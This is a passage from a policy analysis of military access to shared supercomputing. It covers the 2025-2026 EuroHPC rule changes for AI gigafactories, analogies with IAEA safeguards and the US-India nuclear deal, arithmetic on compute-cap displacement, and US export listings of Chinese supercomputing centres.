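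Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the Union has ever used the exception for defence. Article 17 does not require anyone to publish a request, and the yearly usage reports go to the board. EuroHPC's members can probably tolerate this, because most of them are allies. In a facility shared by rivals, a government would want to know whether a machine it had helped to buy was being used by another country's army.

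### How the civilian focus disappeared

On 15 July 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the regulation, mainly to make room for gigafactories and quantum technologies. It explained the change to Article 16(1) in a single sentence of its explanatory memorandum, writing that the change would allow the use of EuroHPC supercomputers "for civilian and security applications". The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments very targeted.

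The drafters deleted the article's reference to civilian work, though they could have written "civilian and security applications" instead. The deletion went further than the reason they had given, because the new wording does not distinguish a border agency's work from an army's. It also left a stray "applications" in the draft articles, which appear in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* and would have opened the machines to users from "the public and private sectors applications".

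The European Parliament had only a consultative role. Its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), adopted on 17 December, proposes many changes, including tighter limits on foreign companies, more attention to water use and easier access for small firms. It leaves the new Article 16(1) unchanged, including a stray word in the text.

In an October draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the governments tidied the sentence but did not restore the civilian focus. They also cut a recital's whole list of industries that need large amounts of computing, from biotechnology to defence, though the Parliament's version kept it. By late November no delegation objected to the compromise text, according to a note prepared for ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation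 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The final law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), followed on 16 January and took effect four days later.

The process took six months. The Council can amend EuroHPC's rules by a qualified majority, whereas at CERN a single government could have blocked such a change.

Under the new Article 16(1), most EuroHPC supercomputers serve primarily publicly funded research, "public sector applications" and innovation by smaller firms. A defence ministry is part of the public sector, so it can now arguably use them on the same terms as a weather service. The article does not prevent a host government from giving its national share to its armed forces. A small drone maker seeking free computing time no longer has to present its product as civilian, although its application must still compete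 with others in the review. Article 17(9) remains useful to the Union mainly as a way to bypass that competition.

Industrial-grade supercomputers, a category meant for companies, have even fewer limits, because they are not required to serve primarily research, the public sector and smaller firms. A large arms maker could become an ordinary customer of such a machine. The Union pays at most 35 percent of the purchase price, and private partners pay the rest. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* includes a Governing Board decision of November 2026 approving the launch of a tender for one such machine.

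### EU research funds open to dual-use work

The rules on research funding changed in the same winter. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025), adopted on 19 December, opened several civilian EU programmes to defence. The law's main stated reason is Russia's war against Ukraine.

Several of its recitals link AI computing to defence. Recital 4 states that AI gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. Recital 14 describes AI factories and gigafactories as essential for research with dual-use potential and for critical industries, "including the defence industry". Recital 17 extends an EU fund for digital networks to both kinds of facility, partly because defence products and technologies require connected computing. These statements make it much harder to argue that the Union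 meant gigafactories to be civilian, although they do not entitle any army to computing time.

The law's articles do directly affect funding. They add support for dual-use projects to the objectives of the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of EuroHPC's hardware. They also add defence to the programme's list of areas of public interest, which includes health, education and transport. A separate scheme steers EU money towards critical technologies, and the law adds defence technologies to it as a fourth sector, alongside digital technology, clean technology and biotechnology.

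Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme, changed less. Its founding rules give its research an exclusive focus on civil applications, and the new law makes an exception for the EIC Accelerator, a fund for start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator may now support products with potential dual use if they also advance a civilian use, and it may buy shares in companies that develop critical defence technologies. The rest of Horizon Europe keeps its civil focus. The terms of an ordinary Horizon grant therefore still limit a university to civilian work on a EuroHPC machine, whatever the machine's own rules allow.

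The exception is part of the budget that runs to 2027, and the law leaves the next budget to later negotiations. The law also requires the Commission to monitor how the exception works. The new Article 16(1) of the EuroHPC rules contains no comparable duty to report military use.

### Which rules apply to a gigafactory

A gigafactory is a facility that can handle very large AI models from development to mass use. The Council of the European Union expected each to have more than 100,000 advanced chips and cost €3 billion to €5 billion. Neither the Union nor most governments want to pay that alone, so a consortium, normally including private companies, will build and run each one with public support.

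The old civilian focus no longer exists for any EuroHPC machine, so it does not cover gigafactories. The remaining text of Article 16(1) probably does not cover them either, because gigafactories have their own article, 12b, and one of its paragraphs lists "EuroHPC supercomputers, AI factories or AI gigafactories" as if they were separate things. If they are, the defence exception in Article 17(9) may not cover gigafactories, since it grants access only to "EuroHPC supercomputers".

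Paragraph 14(c) of Article 12b requires the Governing Board to write specific rules for allocating the Union's access time to "projects and activities related to security". The provision was in neither the Council's October draft nor the Parliament's text, so the governments added it late.

It is unclear whether "security" includes defence. Another paragraph of Article 12b refers to the Union's "security and defence interests", so a government that wanted to keep armies out could argue that the drafters would have mentioned defence here if they had meant to include it. Governments that wanted to let armies in could cite the recital on key infrastructure, adopted four weeks earlier. The second argument looks stronger, because every other change that winter went in that direction, but the board could decide either way in its rules.

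### A gigafactory with 100,000 chips

The Union may pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must at least match that amount. The consortium pays the rest, as well as the running costs. If the equipment for a gigafactory with 100,000 chips cost €3 billion and the Union paid its maximum of €510 million, the participating countries would pay at least €510 million and the consortium at most €1.98 billion.

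The access time of the Union and the participating countries is proportional to what they paid towards the equipment. With the maximum Union share and an exact match from one country, the division would look like this:

| Holder | Share of time | Equivalent in chips | Chip-hours a year | Who decides about military users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 17% | 17,000 | 149 million | EuroHPC's Governing Board, through its security rules |
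| Host country | 17% | 17,000 | 149 million | The national government |
| Consortium | 66% | 66,000 | 578 million | The consortium, within its hosting agreement |

The chip-hours are calculated for a machine that never stops, so the real figures would be somewhat lower. The host country's share would be larger if it paid more than the minimum.

The board's security rules therefore cover at most 17 percent of the machine. If the board set aside one-twentieth of the Union's time for security projects, they would get the equivalent of 850 chips running all year, less than 1 percent of the facility. If the chips were no faster than H100s and ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a security agency could use them to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. A defence ministry with the host country's whole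 share could finish the same run in less than two days. Chips bought in 2026 or later would be faster.

Displacement can also happen inside a single building. If the board barred all military work from the Union's 17,000 chips, the host government could send its university researchers to compete for time on those chips and give its own 17,000 to the army. The army would then have as much computing as before, without breaking the ban. To prevent this, a civilian-use clause would have to cover all three shares, as the 2021 clause did on the older machines.

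The consortium's share has the fewest public controls. The consortium's hosting agreement with EuroHPC must set out the arrangements for using the machine, so the two sides could agree to exclude weapons work, but the 2026 regulation does not require this. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying governments must approve access agreements with foreign entities that might raise security concerns, and any significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose. An ordinary contract with a European missile maker would need neither approval. The host's yearly audit report to the board covers only the use of the Union's computing time.

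Price may affect military use as much as permission does. The Union's share of computing time is free for "entities governed by public law", which normally include European defence ministries. An admitted ministry would therefore pay nothing unless the board's security rules provide otherwise, while a large company with a commercial project would have to pay.

A defence ministry might benefit from the supercomputers even if an access rule barred it from using them. The Union may give free computing time to competitively selected European projects that develop open frontier models, and those models must be "widely available to public authorities across Europe". Armed forces are public authorities, so they could use the models.

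### Who votes on the security rules

The Governing Board decides on the Union's access time to gigafactories by a qualified majority. The Union must agree, along with at least 55 percent of the member states in EuroHPC, and those states must have at least 65 percent of the group's population. Only the Union can block a decision on its own. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, could not block a rule that admitted armies even if they voted together.

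Countries outside the Union that take part in EuroHPC have no vote on whether the Union's hours on a gigafactory also go to military work. Norway is one of them, although its researchers can apply for those hours. At CERN, by contrast, each member state has one vote in the Council. Countries asked to join a pooled facility on Norway's terms would be wise to get the rule on military use into the founding text.

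### Ownership tests in place of a purpose test

The rules on foreign users became more detailed as the limits on military purposes loosened. Users of the Union's share of a gigafactory must live or have an establishment in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU programmes. Companies from other countries may join a consortium only if this does not harm the Union's security and defence interests. The same eligibility conditions apply to users from outside the Union.

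The December 2025 law lets the Commission restrict calls on dual-use technologies to organisations controlled by member states or their nationals, for duly justified security reasons. The Commission may then apply the same restriction to the use of computing capacity funded by those calls. A Munich firm with an American parent could therefore lose access to a machine funded through a dual-use call, even if the firm only wanted to train a customer-service assistant.

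EuroHPC's rules therefore now depend much more on who controls an applicant than on whether the work is military. A European arms maker can pass these tests more easily than a Chinese train manufacturer with no defence business. This is at least coherent for a union of mostly allied states, since they worry about the same outsiders. A global facility would have no agreed outsiders, and each member would want the others kept away from any machine its own forces were using.

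### Openness, partners and the price of a second machine

In December 2025, the Parliament and the Council justified admitting defence users on the grounds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed member states to a high risk of conventional military threats, and that the Union's budget had to do more for defence. They added that small defence companies find it harder than others to raise money. The Commission had already named defence among the sectors that "demand substantial computing resources".

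Cost strengthens their case. Each gigafactory costs €3 billion to €5 billion, so a country that needs one for its army only a tenth of the time would waste much of that money by building its own. Sharing would save less on classified work, which may need separate chips and networks, and staff with security clearance. A ministry that can't give a consortium's engineers access to its data might end up with a fenced-off hall in the gigafactory, which would amount to building most of a second machine. Sharing makes more sense for unclassified work such as logistics, translation or weather forecasting.

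No institution defended the civilian focus in the 2025 drafts. The best statement of the case for it is the Council's own 2021 regulation, which tied free access to open science and called for international cooperation with an access policy "mainly based on reciprocity". Secret work is incompatible with the open-science condition. Article 12b puts no general duty to publish on gigafactory users, so the Union's largest machines lack the check that did most to keep weapons research out of CERN. The Parliament asked to reserve computing time for organisations that follow open-science principles, but the final law reserves it for EU-funded research projects in general.

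Glazov's worry at DESY, that military research would drive away foreign partners, applies less to EuroHPC. Many of its non-EU participants belong to NATO, and it never depended on Russian or Chinese money. EuroHPC is more likely to lose partners because the EU shuts them out of machines used for sensitive work, as the EU's new rules on dual-use calls permit.

Although the Parliament and the Council support opening to defence, they kept the civil focus of Horizon Europe outside the Accelerator and justified the Accelerator exception by the "severity of the threat". They could have used the same argument for a limited exception in EuroHPC, lasting only as long as the emergency and with a duty to report on it. The EuroHPC regulation already had an exception for security and defence, and the Commission did not explain in its proposal why that was not enough.

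## Nuclear supplies: when civilian aid frees material for weapons

Inside a gigafactory, a host government could move its researchers to the Union's chips and give its own chips to the army. The same kind of swap is familiar from nuclear trade. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has helped countries with reactors, fuel and training on condition that they not use the help for military work. Its inspectors can check that supplied fuel stays in a country's power stations, but they can't control what happens to the fuel those stations would otherwise have burned. This became a major objection when the United States moved to reopen nuclear trade with India in 2005.

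### The rule against furthering any military purpose

Article II of the Agency's Statute, which dates from October 1956, requires the Agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". This is a purpose test, like CERN's, and it is broad enough to rule out assistance for a submarine reactor as well as a bomb. It does not exclude military bodies as such, so an army hospital could in principle receive equipment for treating cancer.

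The drafters planned something close to a pool, in which member states could put nuclear material at the Agency's disposal and its Board of Governors would allocate it to projects, taking the needs of poorer regions into account. Contributing states had no right to choose which project received their material. In practice, governments have mostly bought fuel directly from one another, and the Agency is better known for its inspectors than for supplying material.

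A country that wants help must explain the purpose and extent of its project, and the Agency may send experts to examine it before the Board decides. The country then promises not to use the help to further any military purpose and accepts the Agency's checks, called safeguards. Under Article XII, the Agency can examine a reactor's design, demand operating records and send inspectors, who have access at all times to the relevant places, data and staff. The controls also cover what the project produces, so plutonium made in a supplied reactor must stay in peaceful use, and the Agency can require the country to deposit any surplus with it. A country that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the breach can lose the aid and have to return the material. The Board must also report the breach to the UN Security Council.

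Most inspections today are based instead on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, relies mainly on material accountancy, supplemented by cameras and seals.

Accountancy works much like a warehouse stock check. If a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg of enriched uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should hold 410 kg. If inspectors find 408 kg, they record 2 kg as unaccounted for and state their margin of error. If that margin is 3 kg, the 2 kg gap could be measurement error, but a 20 kg gap would need explaining. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA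 safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

INFCIRC/153 also protects secrets. The Agency may not publish what its inspectors learn about a plant, and a state can ask them to study a sensitive design on the state's premises so that no copy leaves the country.

### Paragraph 14 and fuel for submarines

The NPT bars countries without nuclear weapons from making them, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) explains that the committee that negotiated INFCIRC/153 therefore had to provide for material that a state moves out of peaceful use. It did so in paragraph 14, a defence exception meant mainly for naval reactors.

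A state that wants to use paragraph 14 must tell the Agency about the military activity. It must confirm that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons and that the activity breaks no promise to keep the material in peaceful use. The state and the Agency then agree on how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The Agency's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

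Under INFCIRC/153, a state's promise not to use an Agency project to further any military purpose continues to apply. A country can therefore withdraw uranium that it mined itself or bought without a peaceful-use condition, but not uranium that came through the Agency. A shared computing facility could similarly prohibit military work on its chips while leaving states free to do that work on their own.

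No state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Canada might have been the first, but it gave up its late-1980s plan for a fleet of nuclear submarines, a case covered in the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). Australia is now the leading candidate. Under the AUKUS partnership, Britain and the United States are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons.

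On 10 September 2026 the British diplomat Sonia Farrey, speaking for the three partners, told the Agency's Board that it would receive an arrangement once Australia and the Agency's secretariat had agreed on one. Her speech, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), answered China, which keeps putting the matter on the Board's agenda and disputes that the transfer is legitimate. Farrey said that the drafters of the NPT had foreseen naval reactors and that paragraph 14 exists for them. She seems to be right about the text, but Australia is negotiating in confidence, as the rules allow, so other states must wait to judge whether the checks are good enough.

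Brazil wants to fuel a submarine with uranium it enriches itself. It told the Agency in December 2021 that it would seek special procedures for the fuel (IAEA, 2024), and it submitted a first proposal in May 2022 (Brazil, 2022). The procedures fall under Article 13 of the safeguards agreement that Brazil shares with Argentina, which serves the same purpose as paragraph 14. An encyclopedia article, *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, describes the question as still unresolved. The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, which leaves time to settle it (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). South Korea also plans to have nuclear submarines and may be next. In November 2026 the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, welcomed its commitment to non-proliferation (The Korea Herald, 2026, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment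 amid nuclear submarine plans*).

### Fourteen of India's 22 reactors

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, with plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India refused to sign the NPT or open all its facilities to inspection, and for about thirty years the main suppliers would not trade with its nuclear industry. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards.

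The separation plan followed in March 2006. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) examines it reactor by reactor. India had 22 power reactors running or under construction, and the plan put 14 of them under safeguards.

| Group | Reactors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-supplied, under safeguards anyway | Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2, two Russian reactors at Kudankulam | 6 |
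| Newly offered for safeguards by 2014 | Rajasthan 3 to 6, two at Kakrapar, two at Narora | 8 |
| Left outside safeguards | Tarapur 3 and 4, Madras 1 and 2, four at Kaiga | 8 |

The eight reactors left out had a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts. India also kept its fast breeder reactors, its enrichment and reprocessing plants and its submarine programme away from inspectors, and reserved the right to classify any future reactor as it liked. It agreed to close CIRUS in 2010.

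India needed the deal because it was running out of uranium. Its mines had not kept up with its power stations, and most of the reactors were running below capacity. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes an unnamed Indian official who told the BBC, "The truth is we were desperate", and said there was fuel only until the end of 2006. Under the deal India could import uranium for the safeguarded reactors, while the military programme would have to rely on uranium from Indian mines. Although the imported fuel would not be used in weapons, every tonne of it burned at the Narora power station would free a tonne of Indian uranium for other uses, including weapons.

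### How much plutonium imported fuel could free

A reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium. To make weapons-grade plutonium, operators must remove the fuel early, before too much of an unwanted isotope builds up, and this uses a lot of uranium. Mian and his colleagues assume that India's weapons reactors extract 1,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel, compared with 7,000 in a power reactor run for electricity. A power reactor switched to weapons-grade production would therefore need seven times as much uranium to produce the same heat.

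Their July 2006 review draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, estimates that the deal would in this way let India make an additional 60 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year in power reactors outside safeguards. That is enough for 12 to 20 warheads at the draft's figure of about 5 kg each.

The figure is consistent with the amounts of uranium involved. A tonne of fuel removed early yields about 0.9 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, so 60 to 100 kg would take roughly 65 to 110 tonnes of uranium. At 29 percent efficiency and three-quarters of full output, the eight newly safeguarded 200-megawatt reactors would burn about 215 tonnes a year. Imports could therefore free more than enough uranium, although some of it would probably go to the other power reactors, which were also short of fuel.

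The draft also estimates that India could go from producing about seven weapons' worth of plutonium a year to between 40 and 50. More than half of that increase would come from a breeder reactor then under construction, with a projected output of 130 to 140 kg a year. The breeder needed no imported uranium, so its contribution has little to do with displacement. It could serve the weapons programme because the plan left it outside safeguards, which is a flaw in where the negotiators drew the line.

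Robert Einhorn, a former American official, made the political case against the deal in a 2006 statement published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. He argued that India had gained access to the uranium it needed while keeping complete freedom to expand its production of weapons material.

In *Atoms for War?*, Tellis (2006) defended the deal against critics who, he argued, assume that India wants the largest arsenal it can build and that a uranium shortage has held it back. He rejected both assumptions. The fuel figures support him on the second, at least for an arsenal growing at the pace of 2006. CIRUS and Dhruva, the two reactors that made India's weapons plutonium, together used only about 36 tonnes of fuel a year. A government that cared most about warheads could have supplied them first and accepted power shortages. The supply of uranium limited only a much larger programme,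 which India may never have wanted.

Tellis also objected more broadly to critics' claim that the deal broke the NPT's ban on helping other countries to make nuclear weapons. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he replied that this reasoning would rule out all trade with India, because the gains from any trade free some resources for its weapons programme. This is a good argument against treating every case of displacement as a breach, but it doesn't show that all cases are alike. While the suppliers' embargo lasted, India could not spend its profits from selling textiles on foreign uranium. Aid frees the most resources for the military when it supplies an input that the country can't buy.

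### What happened to India's stockpile

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its restrictions in September 2008. If India had then made an extra 60 to 100 kg of plutonium a year, the extra would have totaled 360 to 600 kg by the end of 2014.

Outside estimates show no such surge. Mian and his colleagues put the stock at about 500 kg in 2006. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) cites an Institute for Science and International Security estimate of about 550 kg for the end of 2014. That is less than ordinary production should have yielded, since Dhruva alone could add 20 to 25 kg a year. The same institute had suggested 575 kg for the end of 2004, so its analysts must have changed their methods or assumptions. Carnegie also cites a much higher estimate, by an analyst named Ahmed, of 800 to 1,000 kg at the end of 2013. Ordinary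 production would have brought the stock to about 700 kg by then, so his range allows for some displacement, though mostly at a slower rate than the draft described as possible.

Dyakov, writing for Carnegie's Russian site, estimates 540 kg of plutonium, give or take 180 kg. That uncertainty is about as large as two or three years of the extra production that Mian and his colleagues feared. Inspectors could reduce it at a safeguarded plant, but they are not allowed into the plants that hold this plutonium.

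India still has the means to expand. Dyakov estimates that it can produce about 140 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a study by Harvard's Belfer Center found that eight Indian power reactors were still outside safeguards, as were about 5 tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium that India holds as a strategic reserve. Reactor-grade plutonium is less suitable for weapons but can be used in them.

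Pakistan asked for the same deal in 2005, and the United States refused. In April 2006, Pakistan's nuclear command authority cited the extra material India could make and announced that Pakistan would meet its own needs for deterrence. South Asian Voices (2026) reports that Pakistan now worries about India's breeder reactor. The deal therefore affected Pakistan's plans, even though there is only weak evidence that India used the freed uranium for weapons. A shared computing facility could create the same suspicion among its members, who would see a neighbour move civilian work there and have to guess what that neighbour was doing with its own chips.

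### The same sum with chips

The argument over India was partly about whether uranium was really scarce. A global compute cap would deliberately make chips scarce. A state that moved civilian work into the pool would then free up room under the cap for military work, which it couldn't get by buying more chips. Without a cap, the move would save the state money, but its army could have bought more chips anyway.

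Suppose a state can use 100 units of compute at home, and uses 60 for civilian work and 40 for military work. It then joins a pool that bars military users, and moves 30 units of its civilian work there. This frees 30 units at home, so the state can raise its military use from 40 units to 70 even though its military never uses the pool.

The gain depends on whether the state would have done the pooled work anyway. If the 30 units go to projects that would not otherwise exist, the state still needs 60 units at home for its existing civilian work, and the military share stays at 40. For example, if a university team that has never had more than four chips uses the pool to train a large protein model, that frees almost no compute for the army.

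One remedy is to deduct pooled time from the national allowance. A state that uses 30 units in the pool may then use only 70 at home. It uses 30 of those for its remaining civilian work and has 40 left for the military, as before.

| Case | Home allowance | Civilian work at home | Civilian work in the pool | Left for military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Pool takes over existing work | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
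| Pool runs only new work | 100 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Existing work, with deduction | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| New work, with deduction | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

As the last row shows, a full deduction penalizes a state for doing new civilian work, because the state must cut something at home to make room. In general, if the pool takes over *d* units of existing work and the state uses *p* units of pooled time in total, the military can have 40 + *d* units without a deduction and 40 + *d* − *p* with one. Deducting only *d* would be fairer, but the operator would have to know what the state would have done without the pool, and every government would insist that its projects were new.

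The deduction also works badly for the states that need the pool most. Suppose a state has the same allowance of 100 but owns only 50 units of hardware, with 30 in civilian use and 20 in military use. If the pool takes over the work that occupied the 30 civilian units, the military can use all 50. The deduction has no effect because the reduced allowance of 70 is still more than the state owns. To prevent this shift, the rule would have to make the state switch off 30 of its own units, and a state already short of chips would have little reason to join on those terms.

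The deduction fails altogether if the cap exempts military compute. In the original example, the cap would then cover only the 60 civilian units. The state moves 30 of them into the pool, and the deduction cuts its civilian allowance to 30. It no longer needs the other 30 for civilian work, so it relabels them as military, and its army has 70 units again. The state could also buy more military chips, since the exemption has no ceiling. A deduction can limit military use only if military and civilian chips count towards the same total.

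Defence ministries would resist letting inspectors see their computing. A compromise could follow Paragraph 14, which requires a state to report how much nuclear material it has withdrawn but not what the navy does with it. A compute treaty could likewise require states to declare the number and type of chips their armed forces hold, and count those chips towards the cap, without requiring them to disclose what the chips run. Other states would still need a way to check the declared number, which is hard if the chips are in a bunker.

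### Copies

Some of the accounting would be easier for compute than for uranium. The operator of a shared facility can log each user's hours almost exactly, whereas a fuel plant always has some measurement error. A country can also save uranium for decades, but it can't stockpile access time because an unused chip-hour is lost. But a state can move its own chips from civilian to military work in minutes, while India would have needed years of early refuelling and reprocessing to turn its spare uranium into warheads.

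The nuclear analogy breaks down for trained models because they can be copied. Inspectors can weigh nuclear fuel, seal it and trace it between plants, and a kilogram in a power station cannot also be in a bomb. But if a civilian team uses 10 units of pooled time to build a translation model, the army can run a copy on its own chips. If the project was new, the table would show no gain for the military, even though the army would have received a model it did not have to train. Deducting the 10 units would not help, because the army can keep copying the model long after the state has accounted for the time.

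The Agency can demand its material back from a country that breaks its promise. A computing facility could order a user to delete a model, but it could not confirm that no copy remained. The closest equivalent to the Statute's controls on plutonium would be to keep the weights inside the facility and only let users send questions to the model. The operator could then watch for military use. But a hospital using the model would have to keep sending its patients' data to the facility, and a small state would still depend on a machine that other governments could shut it out of.

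## China's national supercomputing centres: shared machines under export restrictions

The operator of a shared computing facility can decide who uses it, but usually depends on other countries for chips. The United States restricted exports to three of China's national supercomputing centres in 2015 and to four more in 2021, citing the centres' support for nuclear weapons or other military programmes. The restrictions cover parts for civilian research as well as weapons work, so military use of a centre can cause its other users to lose their supply of hardware.

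### Chemists on a machine from a military university

The centres provide computing time to universities, companies and government bodies, much as EuroHPC's machines do, but within one country. Some are closely tied to universities. The Guangzhou centre's official address is at Sun Yat-sen University, and American officials recorded Room 213 of a drug research institute as one of the Zhengzhou centre's addresses. Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen, directs both the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centres, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026).

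The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military, built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers for the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. A chemist in Guangzhou could therefore study catalysts on a machine designed by military engineers, without knowing who else was using it.

### The listings of 2015 and 2021

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Both listings took effect without a public comment period.

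| | February 2015 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | Changsha, Guangzhou, Tianjin | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi, Zhengzhou |
| Listed with them | NUDT | Three chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center |
| Stated ground | Nuclear explosive activities | Support for military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction |
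| Licence applications | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that NUDT used American processors and boards to build the TianHe machines, which are "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) is much vaguer. It gives one sentence of grounds for all seven organisations, and the "and/or" in that sentence leaves open whether the Zhengzhou centre, for example, had anything to do with weapons of mass destruction.

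In both cases, officials began with a suspicion about what the computing was for, but the restriction they imposed depends on who the user is. The licence requirement covers every item subject to American export rules, so a processor needs the same licence whether it will be used to model proteins or warheads.

To add an organisation to the list, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Adding an organisation takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a centre that stopped all military work would have to convince every department to get off the list.

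### What outsiders know about the military work

Neither notice describes a particular weapons project at a centre. The most direct public evidence concerns the companies and institutes that build the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) states that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, had publicly acknowledged military users. It also states that a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owns the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology.

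The evidence on hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, also concerns a supplier, Phytium. The day before the 2021 listing, the Washington Post reported that a military research site in south-west China was simulating hypersonic flight on a supercomputer with Phytium chips. That supports the case against Phytium, but the machine was not at one of the shared centres. According to Silicon UK's *US Blacklists Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities*, the Commerce Department accused the seven organisations of involvement in building supercomputers for China's military. That accusation fits the three chip designers better than it fits a centre that mainly runs machines for others.

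American officials may well have had better evidence that they kept secret, but a civilian user of the Jinan centre could not check it or find out how much of the machine's time, if any, had gone to the military.

### Chips, new processors and missing results

People can keep using a listed centre's existing computer, but the listing hurts the centre later, when it needs spare parts or a faster machine. Intel confirmed in 2015 that the US government had refused it a licence to supply Xeon processors for Chinese supercomputer projects. A trade report from that April, reposted by galazxynews (2015), linked the refusal to the listed centres but relied on an unnamed source.

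The Guangzhou centre later upgraded TianHe-2 by replacing its Intel accelerators with ones designed by NUDT. The restriction therefore made the centre more dependent on a military university. The centre's users also had to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar chip, which can take a research group months.

China was already developing its own processors before the first listing. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new machine at the Wuxi centre that used a Chinese chip, became the world's fastest supercomputer, and its designers must have started years earlier. The listings probably sped up the shift to Chinese chips.

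Chinese centres also stopped sending results to the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates this to 2023, after years of export controls, while Jon Peddie Research (2026) writes that China had submitted no result on the main test since 2019. The two sources may be counting different things, because old machines can stay on the list without a new submission. Withholding results helped centres under export restrictions, because American officials could use a published entry to learn which chips a centre had obtained. It also made it harder for foreign scientists to judge the machines.

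China returned to the top of the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, at the Shenzhen centre. The builder was the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, a name that the 2021 notice gives as an alias of the listed centre. LineShine uses a custom Chinese processor and no graphics chips, the type that most AI work relies on. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives these results for it and for El Capitan, the American machine it overtook:

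| Test | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional high-precision arithmetic, exaflops | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Data-heavy scientific work, petaflops | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| Mixed precision, closer to AI work, exaflops | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Energy efficiency, gigaflops per watt | 52.07 | 60.94 |

LineShine is an excellent machine for meteorologists in Shenzhen, but it is less useful to a team training a large protein model, because it is less than half as fast as El Capitan on the test that most resembles AI work. Reuters attributes the lack of advanced AI chips to American controls on the tools for making them. Those controls apply far beyond the listed centres, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the listings themselves.

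LineShine was still first on the TOP500 list in November 2026, but China had only 18 systems on the list against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The list leaves out most of large technology companies' AI data centres, so it is a poor guide to either country's total computing power.

### China's reply and America's own weapons machines

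China's foreign ministry responded to the 2021 listing by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese technology. It predicted that the pressure would only strengthen China's resolve to innovate. Officials in Shenzhen later presented LineShine as proof of self-reliance "across the entire stack". Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California research institute, told Reuters that China wanted the world to think export controls were useless and hoped people would ignore the details. The test results show that the controls did not stop China from building a very fast supercomputer, but the controls do seem to have made it weaker for AI.

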